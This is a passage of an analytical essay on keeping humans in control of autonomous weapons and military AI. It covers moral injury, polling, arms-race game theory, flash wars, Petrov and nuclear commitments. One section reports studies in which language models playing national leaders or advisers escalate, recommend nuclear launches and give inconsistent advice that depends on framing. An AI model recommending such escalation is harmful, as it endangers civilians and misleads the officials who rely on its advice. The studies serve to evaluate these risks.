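Killing can also harm the person who does it. *Moral injury* is damage to people's conscience after they commit, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their values. It typically involves guilt and shame, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder is rooted more in fear. If machines did the killing, fewer soldiers would probably suffer moral injury. Scharre has made this point, although he also thinks somebody ought to bear the moral burden of war. Others see the likely reduction in trauma as a moral reason to use the machines.

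In *Conscientious Centaurs*, however, US Navy officer Alexander (2025) expects people who work closely with machines to feel responsible for what the machines do. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held something like funerals for destroyed ones and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. Soldiers who think of a weapon as a teammate, or as an extension of themselves, may not be indifferent when it kills a child.

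He also uses an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child who has darted into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but we would expect him to feel terrible, and would think less of him if he didn't. An officer whose carefully launched weapon hits an ambulance could be in the same position. Operators who lose the power to decide may feel even worse, because they may have to watch an attack they consider wrong and cannot stop.

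Alexander's theory concerns weapons that few people have used, and he has no data on their operators. The nearest evidence comes from drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, while others found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Distance evidently doesn't protect people from distress. But drone crews take part in the decision to fire and often watch their targets closely, so we may learn little from their experience about someone who launches a weapon and never sees whom it kills.

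*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine erode moral restraint. Some users may lose restraint in this way, while others may suffer moral injury. Anyone who wants to keep the human decision faces a dilemma, because the capacity for guilt that makes a soldier refuse an unlawful order also makes that soldier vulnerable to moral injury. Armies that rely on soldiers' consciences therefore owe them training, and care afterwards.

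### What the public accepts

In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people about military AI, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch designed the questions and registered their hypotheses beforehand for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as finding safe evacuation routes, and three involved lethal force. They also said whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

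The table shows average answers in six of the countries.

| | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | "Machines should never ... without human control" (7 = strongly agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
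| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The system that destroys enemy units by itself was the least popular use in all nine countries. Even so, its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

The last two columns seem to contradict each other. Many people apparently reject machines that decide about life and death but tolerate one that does so in practice. The wording may explain part of this, because "defence system" and "enemy units" suggest incoming tanks more than a man at a window. Jungherr and colleagues think a question about an attacking weapon would have drawn more opposition.

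Support for military AI depended mainly on people's views of AI in general. On the 7-point scale, each additional point of belief in AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons made almost no difference to overall support, but went with lower ratings for the system that kills without human intervention. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. They may believe that their country needs a dangerous technology if its enemies have it, but the survey can't confirm this.

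The averages probably overstate support a little. About 1,100 people rated none of the six uses, mostly because they felt unable to judge, and people with moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to be among them. In France, 28.5% said they could not assess any of the uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

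Public opinion matters for legitimacy because governments fight in their citizens' name and with their citizens' money. A democracy that hands lethal decisions to machines against its citizens' wishes needs a very good justification. The Martens Clause, a long-standing provision in the law of war, also gives the public a role by appealing to the "dictates of public conscience". Heyns cited it when discussing which weapons the law should restrict.

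A survey can't show that a weapon is morally acceptable. Majorities have supported cruel practices before, and a person's rating may reflect a good experience with a chatbot more than any thought about targeting. Most respondents will also never be targets of these weapons. They can permit a government to take risks on their behalf, but they can't waive the rights of villagers in another country.

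## What happens if an opponent's machines do not wait for people?

A government can accept every moral reason for requiring a person to approve each attack and still fear that its enemy won't require it. If one side's weapons fire as soon as they find a target while the other side's wait for approval, the side that waits may lose and fail to protect the people it was defending. Because this fear depends on what each side expects the other to do, it can put pressure on a government to drop human approval even where its own forces have plenty of time for it.

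### The case against waiting

When two similar forces meet in the open, the outcome depends a lot on who shoots first. Suppose two swarms of 100 identical drones meet. One fires immediately, and the other waits three seconds for its operator, by which time it has lost 50 drones. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War that if each side loses drones at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays the same. The faster swarm therefore destroys the remaining 50 and ends up with √(100² − 50²), or about 87 drones.

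Supporters of this argument can concede that machines make more mistakes than people and still hold that losing would be worse, because a defeated country can't protect its own civilians or enforce the law of war. They can also argue that an enemy who expects hesitation has more reason to attack. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, wrote in 2025 that armies led by AI agents would win before weaker opponents "even grasp that the game is under way". Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes him, calls the idea that such systems alone will decide wars "technological mysticism", and notes that his company has a Pentagon contract for AI planning tools.

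The swarm example depends on the first salvo destroying half of the waiting drones. If those drones are spread out or hidden, or if a commander has already authorised them to fire at anything hostile in a marked area, the three seconds matter much less.

### What China and Russia are known to do

The argument also holds only if an opponent removes people from its decisions. In 2015, Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, predicted that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation because they distrust their own people. The opposite is just as plausible, because leaders who distrust their officers may also distrust software that acts before they can stop it, and the Chinese Communist Party insists on tight control over its army.

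China's stated policy is compatible with both predictions. In 2018, it told other governments that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately and that can evolve beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict very little. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described Chinese officers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds, but their writings don't show what the army has ordered. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to check.

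The newest evidence on China is an American account of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. Taken literally, Bessent's wording would rule out Phalanx in automatic mode, so both governments presumably mean something weaker.

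Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and wants each state to decide for itself what human control requires. Its practice is better documented than China's. The Molniya drones that hit Zaporizhzhia are good evidence that Russia sometimes uses weapons that nobody can call off, but not that it has a general policy of removing people. Russia and Ukraine both seem to be responding more to jammed radio links than to a belief that people think too slowly.

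### Do faster decisions win battles?

Supporters of the competitive argument often read Boyd's OODA loop as a race. Boyd developed the idea largely from air combat, where a pilot who reacts sooner can get behind an opponent. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues in an essay for CSIS that this reading leaves out most of the second step. In that step, *orientation*, people use their experience, culture and knowledge of the enemy to make sense of what they observe. Orientation determines what they look for next and which options occur to them. An army that completes the cycle quickly with a false picture of the situation only makes its mistake sooner, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

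Johnson also reports that other critics find the cycle useful for dogfights but of little help with insurgencies, civil wars or nuclear crises, where the hard decisions are when to stop and what is worth fighting for. His claim that machines cannot supply the missing understanding is less secure, because he bases it on systems that find patterns in fixed datasets. Newer language models do reason about an enemy's beliefs and intentions, though not always well.

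Speed has won campaigns. In May 1940, German tanks reached the Channel a week after crossing the Meuse, before French headquarters could organise a response. German commanders gained that speed by letting officers at the front decide for themselves, so the example supports delegating decisions to people. A fast victory did not end the fighting in Iraq, where American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then fought an insurgency for years.

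The 2026 war against Iran is a more recent test. AI helped American forces find targets quickly, but in November Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still judged that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make Tehran negotiate away its programme had not succeeded.

Machines that act without waiting for human approval have a good record in some single engagements, such as shooting down a missile or hitting a vehicle after the radio link fails. It is much harder to find a battle that an army won because it had removed human approval. Such weapons are new and armies keep their methods secret, so examples could still emerge. For now, the competitive argument's assumption of an advantage in whole wars is a forecast.

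### A game with two states

Even an uncertain advantage can start a race if each government fears that the other will take it. A simple model from game theory shows when this happens. Two states each decide whether to keep humans in the decision or remove them. If only one state removes them, it gains *a* and its rival loses *a*. If both remove them, neither has an advantage. Automated forces also cause accidents, such as unintended attacks. Each side loses *x* from these accidents if one state has removed humans, and *y* if both have.

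| Choices | Result in general | *a* = 3, *x* = 1, *y* = 3 | *a* = 3, *x* = 4, *y* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep humans | 0 for each | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| Only one removes them | *a* − *x* for that state, −*a* − *x* for its rival | 2 and −4 | −1 and −7 |
| Both remove them | −*y* for each | −3 for each | −6 for each |

With the smaller losses from accidents, each state does better by removing humans, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps them, the state gets 2 by removing them and 0 by keeping them. If the rival removes them, it gets −3 by removing them and −4 by keeping them. Both states therefore remove humans and get −3, although each would get 0 if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the simplest form of the competitive argument.

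With the larger accident losses, a state that is alone in removing humans now gets −1, so neither state has a reason to move first, and mutual restraint is stable. Mutual removal is also stable, because a state whose rival has already removed humans gets −6 if it does the same and −7 if it keeps them. Which outcome occurs depends on trust. If a state believes its rival has removed humans with probability *p*, keeping them is worth −7*p* on average and removing them is worth −1 − 5*p*, so keeping them is better only if *p* is below one half.

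In general, restraint is stable when *x* is at least as large as *a*, meaning that a country that automates alone loses at least as much from accidents as it gains in combat. The numbers here are invented, and real governments don't know theirs. The advantage *a* differs between weapons. It may be large for missile defence, where a crew has only seconds to respond, and close to zero for a planned strike on a bridge. A country could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over missile defence at sea but have no competitive reason to rush its target lists. The competitive argument is often made for "AI in war" as a whole, which hides this difference.

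### What an agreement would need

In the second game, two governments that trust each other need little more than a way to stay reassured. In the first, a promise isn't enough, because a state that breaks it alone gains 2. Inspections could make the promise hold. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheating state before it benefits, and that its rival then removes humans too, leaving the cheating state with −3. On average, cheating brings 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 2 − 5*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds 40%. Inspections can therefore miss some cheating and still deter it, provided the rival responds when they catch it.

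It is difficult to verify that an opponent's weapons wait for human approval, because the difference between weapons that wait and weapons that don't may be a software setting. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't tell from those images whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack. An army could also genuinely require approval in peacetime and switch off that step on the first day of a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that escalate a conflict catastrophically.

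Inspectors could still look for physical signs. A drone without an antenna can't receive approval from an operator, and an army with one control station for 1,000 armed drones probably doesn't intend to approve each attack. States could also keep sealed records of approvals and open them after an incident. These checks would more easily detect a force designed to work without people than one that can switch between working with and without them.

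Sharing information about accidents might help as much as inspections. If automated weapons have an *x* of 4, but governments hide their accidents and everyone believes *x* is 1, governments will play the first game when they could be playing the second. Project Ploughshares recommends reporting incidents, along with verification, though governments have an obvious reason not to disclose their failures.

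In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game with the same order of preferences as the first one here, but with a choice between attacking and doing nothing. Four models played 20 games each in every version. When two players did not know how long the game would last, war broke out in 65% of games, and in 42.5% when they could also send each other non-binding messages. With three players, war broke out in 81.3% of games. When two players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, because neither had a reason to hold back in the last round, which removed the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Chupilkin stresses that language models are not governments, so we can learn little about real states from the percentages. But the pattern fits the older theory that talking helps even without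 enforcement, and that restraint is harder with more rivals, as in a three-way race between the United States, China and Russia.

### Escalation that nobody ordered

One kind of accident in the game is specific to automated forces facing each other. Each side's software may follow its rules correctly, and the two together may still start a fight that neither government wanted.

The usual comparison is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which US market regulators reconstructed in a joint report that September. At 2:32 pm, with prices already falling, an investment company started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, these firms' computers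 traded more than 27,000 contracts, but the firms' combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the original program sell faster.

Share prices then collapsed as well, and the Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. At 2:45:28, a safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices recovered most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. In 2016, a British trader pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day. Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

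Scharre has called the military equivalent a "flash war". For example, one state's border drones might move forward whenever they detect a targeting radar, while the other state's air defences switch on their targeting radars whenever drones move forward. A gust of wind or a faulty sensor could start the cycle. If each side then answers every attack with one that is 20% larger, the attacks are about 38 times the original size after 20 responses. This takes 20 seconds if each response takes a second, but more than three hours if a person has to approve each one and takes ten minutes. The delay doesn't remove the tendency to escalate, but it gives people time to notice it and the two governments time to telephone each other. If the software always answered with an attack 20% smaller, the exchange would die out at any speed.

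The comparison with markets is limited because war lacks several of the things that ended the crash or reduced its harm. No one can pause two opposing armies the way one exchange could pause trading for everyone. Low prices attracted buyers, but damage in a war tends to provoke more damage. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades, whereas deaths are irreversible. Trading programs also interact every day, while rival weapons may interact for the first time in a crisis.

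Even when machines fire without waiting for people, missiles take time to fly, launchers run out of ammunition, and a clash between machines becomes a war only if governments continue it. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan, its nuclear-armed rival. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. People caused the accident, but there was also time for people to treat it as an accident. An automatic rule to return fire could have triggered a strike before India explained the launch.

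Johnson describes how escalation can also happen more slowly. Officers under pressure to keep up may change their software's settings or launch countermeasures on their own, and so cause an escalation their political leaders didn't want. A human in the loop prevents this only if that person knows what the government is trying to achieve.

### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of a person stopping a machine's error concerns nuclear weapons. The American journalist David Hoffman interviewed the officer, Stanislav Petrov, for the Washington Post in 1999 and retold the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty at a secret bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

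Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing, though it was too early for them to detect much. He reported a false alarm, but privately thought his chances of being right were about even. Investigators later found that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

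Petrov, whom people often credit with preventing a nuclear war, removed a serious risk of one, but nobody knows how large that risk was. He could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to pass on the warning and persuade the Soviet leaders to act on it. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the leaders would have launched on an alert about five missiles without further confirmation.

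Petrov's decision is still good evidence for oversight by someone who understands the system's weaknesses, has a second source to compare it with and is willing to contradict it. An officer who had only learned to pass on alarms would probably have passed this one on. Part of Petrov's reasoning could also go into software, for example as a rule that no satellite warning counts until radar confirms it. But somebody would have had to think of that rule before the sun and clouds lined up and caused the false alarm.

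Critics of the Petrov story point out that people have caused near-disasters too. Less than four weeks before the Petrov incident, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. In November 1979, screens at American warning centres showed what looked like a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American ships were forcing to the surface reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

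These cases are a strong objection to the idea that people are naturally the safe part of the system, but they don't show that machines alone would have been safer. In 1979, staff discovered the error by checking other sensors, and on the submarine one person restrained another. In the cases that ended well, a second check could overrule the first, and there was enough time to use it. We also know only about crises that ended without nuclear war, which makes any record of near-disasters look more reassuring than it should.

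### Promises about nuclear weapons

The competitive argument also applies to nuclear forces. If an enemy's first strike could kill a country's leaders before they respond, a machine that retaliates by itself might deter the strike. Hoffman describes how Soviet designers considered such a system in the 1980s but built Perimeter instead. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker would decide whether to launch. A system like this can reduce the pressure to act quickly, because leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is false. The danger is that the system could also act on a wrong signal.

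In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 promise is broader, because "informing" also covers the warnings and analysis that leaders rely on. The Biden–Xi statement concerns only the decision, so it would allow an AI to produce everything a president sees before deciding.

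In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised some form of human control. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons. Perry World House says governments can fairly easily disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but notes that they have made no formal commitments to renounce it. The promises are political statements with no inspections to verify them, and a later government can drop them.

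Recent attempts to go further have produced little. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and these states objected that its vague wording could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, so this account needs confirmation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document.

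In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply.

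Even so, human control of nuclear launch is probably the easiest place to reach an agreement. An accident would do enormous harm, and saving a few seconds gains little for a country whose submarines can retaliate later. Nuclear launch systems are also fewer than drones and rely more on physical equipment. Experts cited by Pravda.Ru propose isolating them from networks that run AI, allowing data in only through one-way connections, and requiring two people with mechanical keys. Inspectors could in principle check such equipment without reading any software, though governments would be very reluctant to show it to them. Perry World House adds that armies adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would not become outdated in a few months.

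### Language models in simulated crises

These promises do not cover what advice a machine may give. Researchers have tested how language models behave in crises by having them play national leaders or their advisers. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, in no predictable pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but tests of newer ones have not settled the question.

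In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the player whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

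At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice and Gemini once. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to simulated accidents that pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum, although some of his footnotes describe them as deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other reduced its own level of force only 25% of the time.

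Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost to both other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this change. However, the deadlines came with different stories, which may explain part of the change. The games also rewarded winning, gave one side a risk-taking leader and had no human players for comparison.

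*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that a model's advice about nuclear war can depend strongly on framing and even on the language it reasons in, which makes that advice a poor basis for a decision. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent and win at once. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Even when the country was going to win anyway, four of the models recommended a launch in all 30 English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up with English instructions, telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English cut the rate at which it recommended a launch from 93% to 37%.

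Few studies of language models in crisis exercises compare them with people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises, including a confrontation over Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Both chose more severe actions as the exercise went on. Escalation is therefore not unique to machines, though the behavior of students in a classroom is weak evidence of how a cabinet would act.

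Models escalated less in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues than in Payne's games. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers asked every question five times. When asked how far to escalate, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22%. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

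The gap between under 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because the lower figure counts individual answers and the higher one counts whole games. If two models each made 20 independent decisions with a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, at least one use would occur in about 54% of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of models and the test format, since Payne's players faced an opponent that also escalated, while Jensen and colleagues asked isolated multiple-choice questions. Neither figure is an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis.

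Inconsistency may be the more practical problem for an army that uses such models as advisers. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others, although only the order of the options had changed. An officer who asks once and receives a cautious recommendation can't tell whether the model would have recommended a nuclear threat or strike if the options had been in a different order.

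## Where in the process should the human decision be placed?

If software changes its recommendation when the options are listed in a different order, an officer's power to refuse that recommendation is of little use. An army can also have people decide earlier, when engineers design and test a system or when a commander deploys it, or later, during an attack. The main proposals differ more on which of these moments matters most than on whether people should decide.

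### Four places for a decision

| Placement | What the person decides | When | What the person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Whether to attack this target | Seconds to days before the attack | The particular target, as far as a screen or file shows it |
| Veto | Whether to stop an attack that the system has started | Usually within seconds | The same, plus any signs that the system is failing |
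| Command before launch | Which types of target to attack, in which area and for how long | Minutes or hours before | The mission and the surroundings, but not which object the weapon will find |
| Design and testing | How the system recognises targets and how many errors are acceptable | Months or years before | Results from many tests, but nothing about the particular battle |

Many systems combine these placements. *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes CODE, an American project for drones that hunt in groups. The operator draws a box on a map for the drones to search, confirms each target they find and then accepts the plan of attack. On an Aegis ship, the commander chooses settings in advance and can require approval for one kind of threat while letting the system fire by itself at another.

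DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a human is in the loop, because the answer depends on where we draw the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, drivers using adaptive cruise control are in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli worries that the phrase encourages officials to add a person at the end and ignore everything people decided earlier. The criticism is fair, but the terms are still a convenient way to describe what a person can do about an individual attack.

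### Centaurs and minotaurs

In 2016, Scharre proposed that people and machines should fight as *centaurs*, teams led by a person. The machine contributes speed, precision and the ability to handle large amounts of data, while the person contributes moral judgement and flexibility when something unexpected happens. One of his main examples was C-RAM, whose operators approve each shot.

The idea of a centaur, a human paired with a machine, comes from chess. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player used a computer, and for some years such pairs could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win, while a commander must also decide what is worth destroying. The comparison suggests that centaurs work best where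 people contribute judgement that the machine lacks, and that their advantage can disappear in narrow tasks such as tracking a missile.

Sparrow and Adam Henschke reply in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* that many teams will look more like the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster at mental work than robots have at moving around and handling objects. It may therefore be easier to replace the officer who chooses the targets than the soldier who loads the gun. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software directs workers to each item they need to fetch, and they couldn't find the goods without it because the goods are stored in an order that suits the algorithm.

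Land warfare offers the most opportunities for minotaurs. Soldiers still have to haul ammunition, build defences and clear buildings, while a computer can combine images from drones and satellites to find and rank targets. On warships, sailors likewise load weapons and repair engines, while software can plan routes and control air defences. Centaurs are more plausible in the air, where machines face fewer obstacles and one pilot can direct several drones. Centaurs also suit decisions that depend on values or unusual circumstances, such as whether to attack next to a hospital. The robots that Ukraine used near Lyptsi in 2024 fit this account because people still had to steer them remotely, but better robots would weaken it.

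A team can become a minotaur without anyone ordering it. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure as a threat, using information from sensors the soldier can't see. If the headset is usually right, ignoring it puts the whole squad at risk, so the soldier gradually comes to treat its advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that Phalanx and C-RAM are already minotaurs because their operators are unlikely to override the machine, but they give no figures for how often operators refuse to fire.

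Some people find it troubling that a machine might send soldiers to their deaths. Kant's ethics forbids treating people merely as tools, and on this view a machine cannot show them the respect this requires. But human officers also send soldiers to die for a larger purpose, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. If machines gave orders that saved more soldiers, an army would need a strong reason not to use them. Soldiers may still object. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found American cadets more willing to deploy in teams led by people than in teams led by machines.

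The two models can also exist in the same force. If software directs a squad and a human captain directs the software, the squad is a minotaur and the company is a centaur. The captain's authority protects civilians only if the captain can see what the software has ordered and has time to change it.

### Is the last moment the worst time to decide?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-moment override is the least reliable way to correct a military system. The operator has little time, may be exhausted and often can't undo a mistake. Santoro wants people to make the main decisions when they design the system. The views are his own, not West Point's.

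Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van approaching after intelligence has linked a threat to a van like it. They look at how it moves, what time it is and whether it behaves like other local traffic. Santoro disputes the common claim that only a human can interpret these clues, arguing that if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle build them into a model. A soldier under fire may not do any better than the model in a situation so new that the model fails.

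Somebody also has to decide how to weigh missed bombs against innocent deaths. Suppose a bomb in the van would kill eight soldiers, while a van without a bomb would carry two civilians. If *p* is the probability of a bomb, letting the van pass leads to 8*p* deaths on average and attacking it leads to 2(1 − *p*). A rule that only minimised deaths would mean attacking whenever *p* exceeded 20%, so up to four in five of the vans destroyed could have no bomb.

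Such a rule would almost certainly break the law of war, which requires soldiers to treat people as civilians when in doubt. A threshold of 90% would spare many more civilians but let through some vans that probably carry bombs. Santoro is right that nobody should improvise this number at a checkpoint. But a fixed threshold leaves out other options, such as blocking the road, unless someone has thought of them beforehand.

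Santoro would keep operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, not to second-guess each attack. This works best for errors that repeat. After the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, it was too late to save the crew, but an operator with the right authority could have taken every battery out of auto-fire mode before the second accident ten days later.

He offers no data, and his argument assumes that the operator has no more information than the machine. It is weaker when the operator has more. The officer over Serbia could see a steeple that the planners had missed, and Petrov knew that his satellites were unreliable. In such cases, a late decision can correct an earlier one if the person has a few seconds and a working control.

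Design can also weaken a human override. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and Davidovic imagines operators who keep rejecting correct targets because something nearby looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading object from the display, and the operators' accuracy in tests improves. But if a real school bus is there in a later operation, the operators may not see it. Testers should check whether operators can still catch the machine's errors, as well as whether they accept its correct recommendations.

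### Limits on targets, area and time

Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) focuses mainly on the decision to launch. Under his proposal for the Pentagon, the army would train and certify the people who use autonomous weapons, specify which commanders may release these weapons, restrict their use, and investigate attacks that go wrong. It would also share what it learns from these investigations, for example through a database like the one it uses for aircraft accidents.

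A battalion or brigade could approve the use of less controversial weapons, while those that operate deep in enemy territory would need approval from a division or a joint task force. Before launch, staff would fill in a checklist of flight paths, permitted areas and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact. They could also restrict the weapon to certain types of target. Deveraux mentions a rule that would allow attacks only on objects such as air defences and tracked vehicles, which are hard to confuse with civilian ones. He thinks such a short list would make the weapons much less useful, and would rather forbid specific uses and leave the rest to commanders.

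Limiting the area and time a weapon can search lowers the chance that it mistakes a civilian vehicle for its target, even if its software is no more accurate. Suppose three civilian lorries an hour enter each square kilometre, and the software mistakes one lorry in 200 for its target. A weapon that searches four square kilometres for 30 minutes encounters six lorries and has about a 3% chance of making at least one mistake. If it searches 40 square kilometres for five hours, it encounters 600 lorries and the chance rises to about 95%, unless it finds its real target first.

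Davidovic sees no important moral difference between choosing one enemy and describing in advance which enemies a weapon may attack within a set area. An operator might select a man because he wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a base. The base's defences could apply the same description to everyone who approaches. Her argument requires the information to be equally good in both cases, which is often difficult because circumstances can change after the description is written. By the time the weapon finds the man, he may have dropped the launcher and raised his hands. Short missions reduce this problem, as does software that can recognise such changes.

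Deveraux's proposed definition of the loop is too broad because it would put every weapon under human control. Even a landmine that kills a farmer years after a war would qualify, since people designed and placed it. A standard that every weapon meets gives an army no reason to reject any of them. His limits on targets, area and time are more useful because a weapon can fail to meet them.

### When is control meaningful?

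DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control that organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017. The strictest, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, requires a commander to be fully aware of the target area, have time to deliberate and be able to stop the attack quickly. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the British campaign group Article 36 ask for predictable technology and a chance to intervene. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires informed decisions, tested weapons and trained operators, but does not require that anyone be able to intervene.

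DiNapoli also leaves out intervention, which he considers inconsistent with what armies already do. He calls control meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. The standard is deliberately flexible, like the "reasonable person" in civil law. A mortar crew doesn't need to know physics, but someone who developed the mortar must understand how it works. By the same standard, an analyst who writes a careful request for ten targets doesn't control the result if even the developers don't know how the software produces it.

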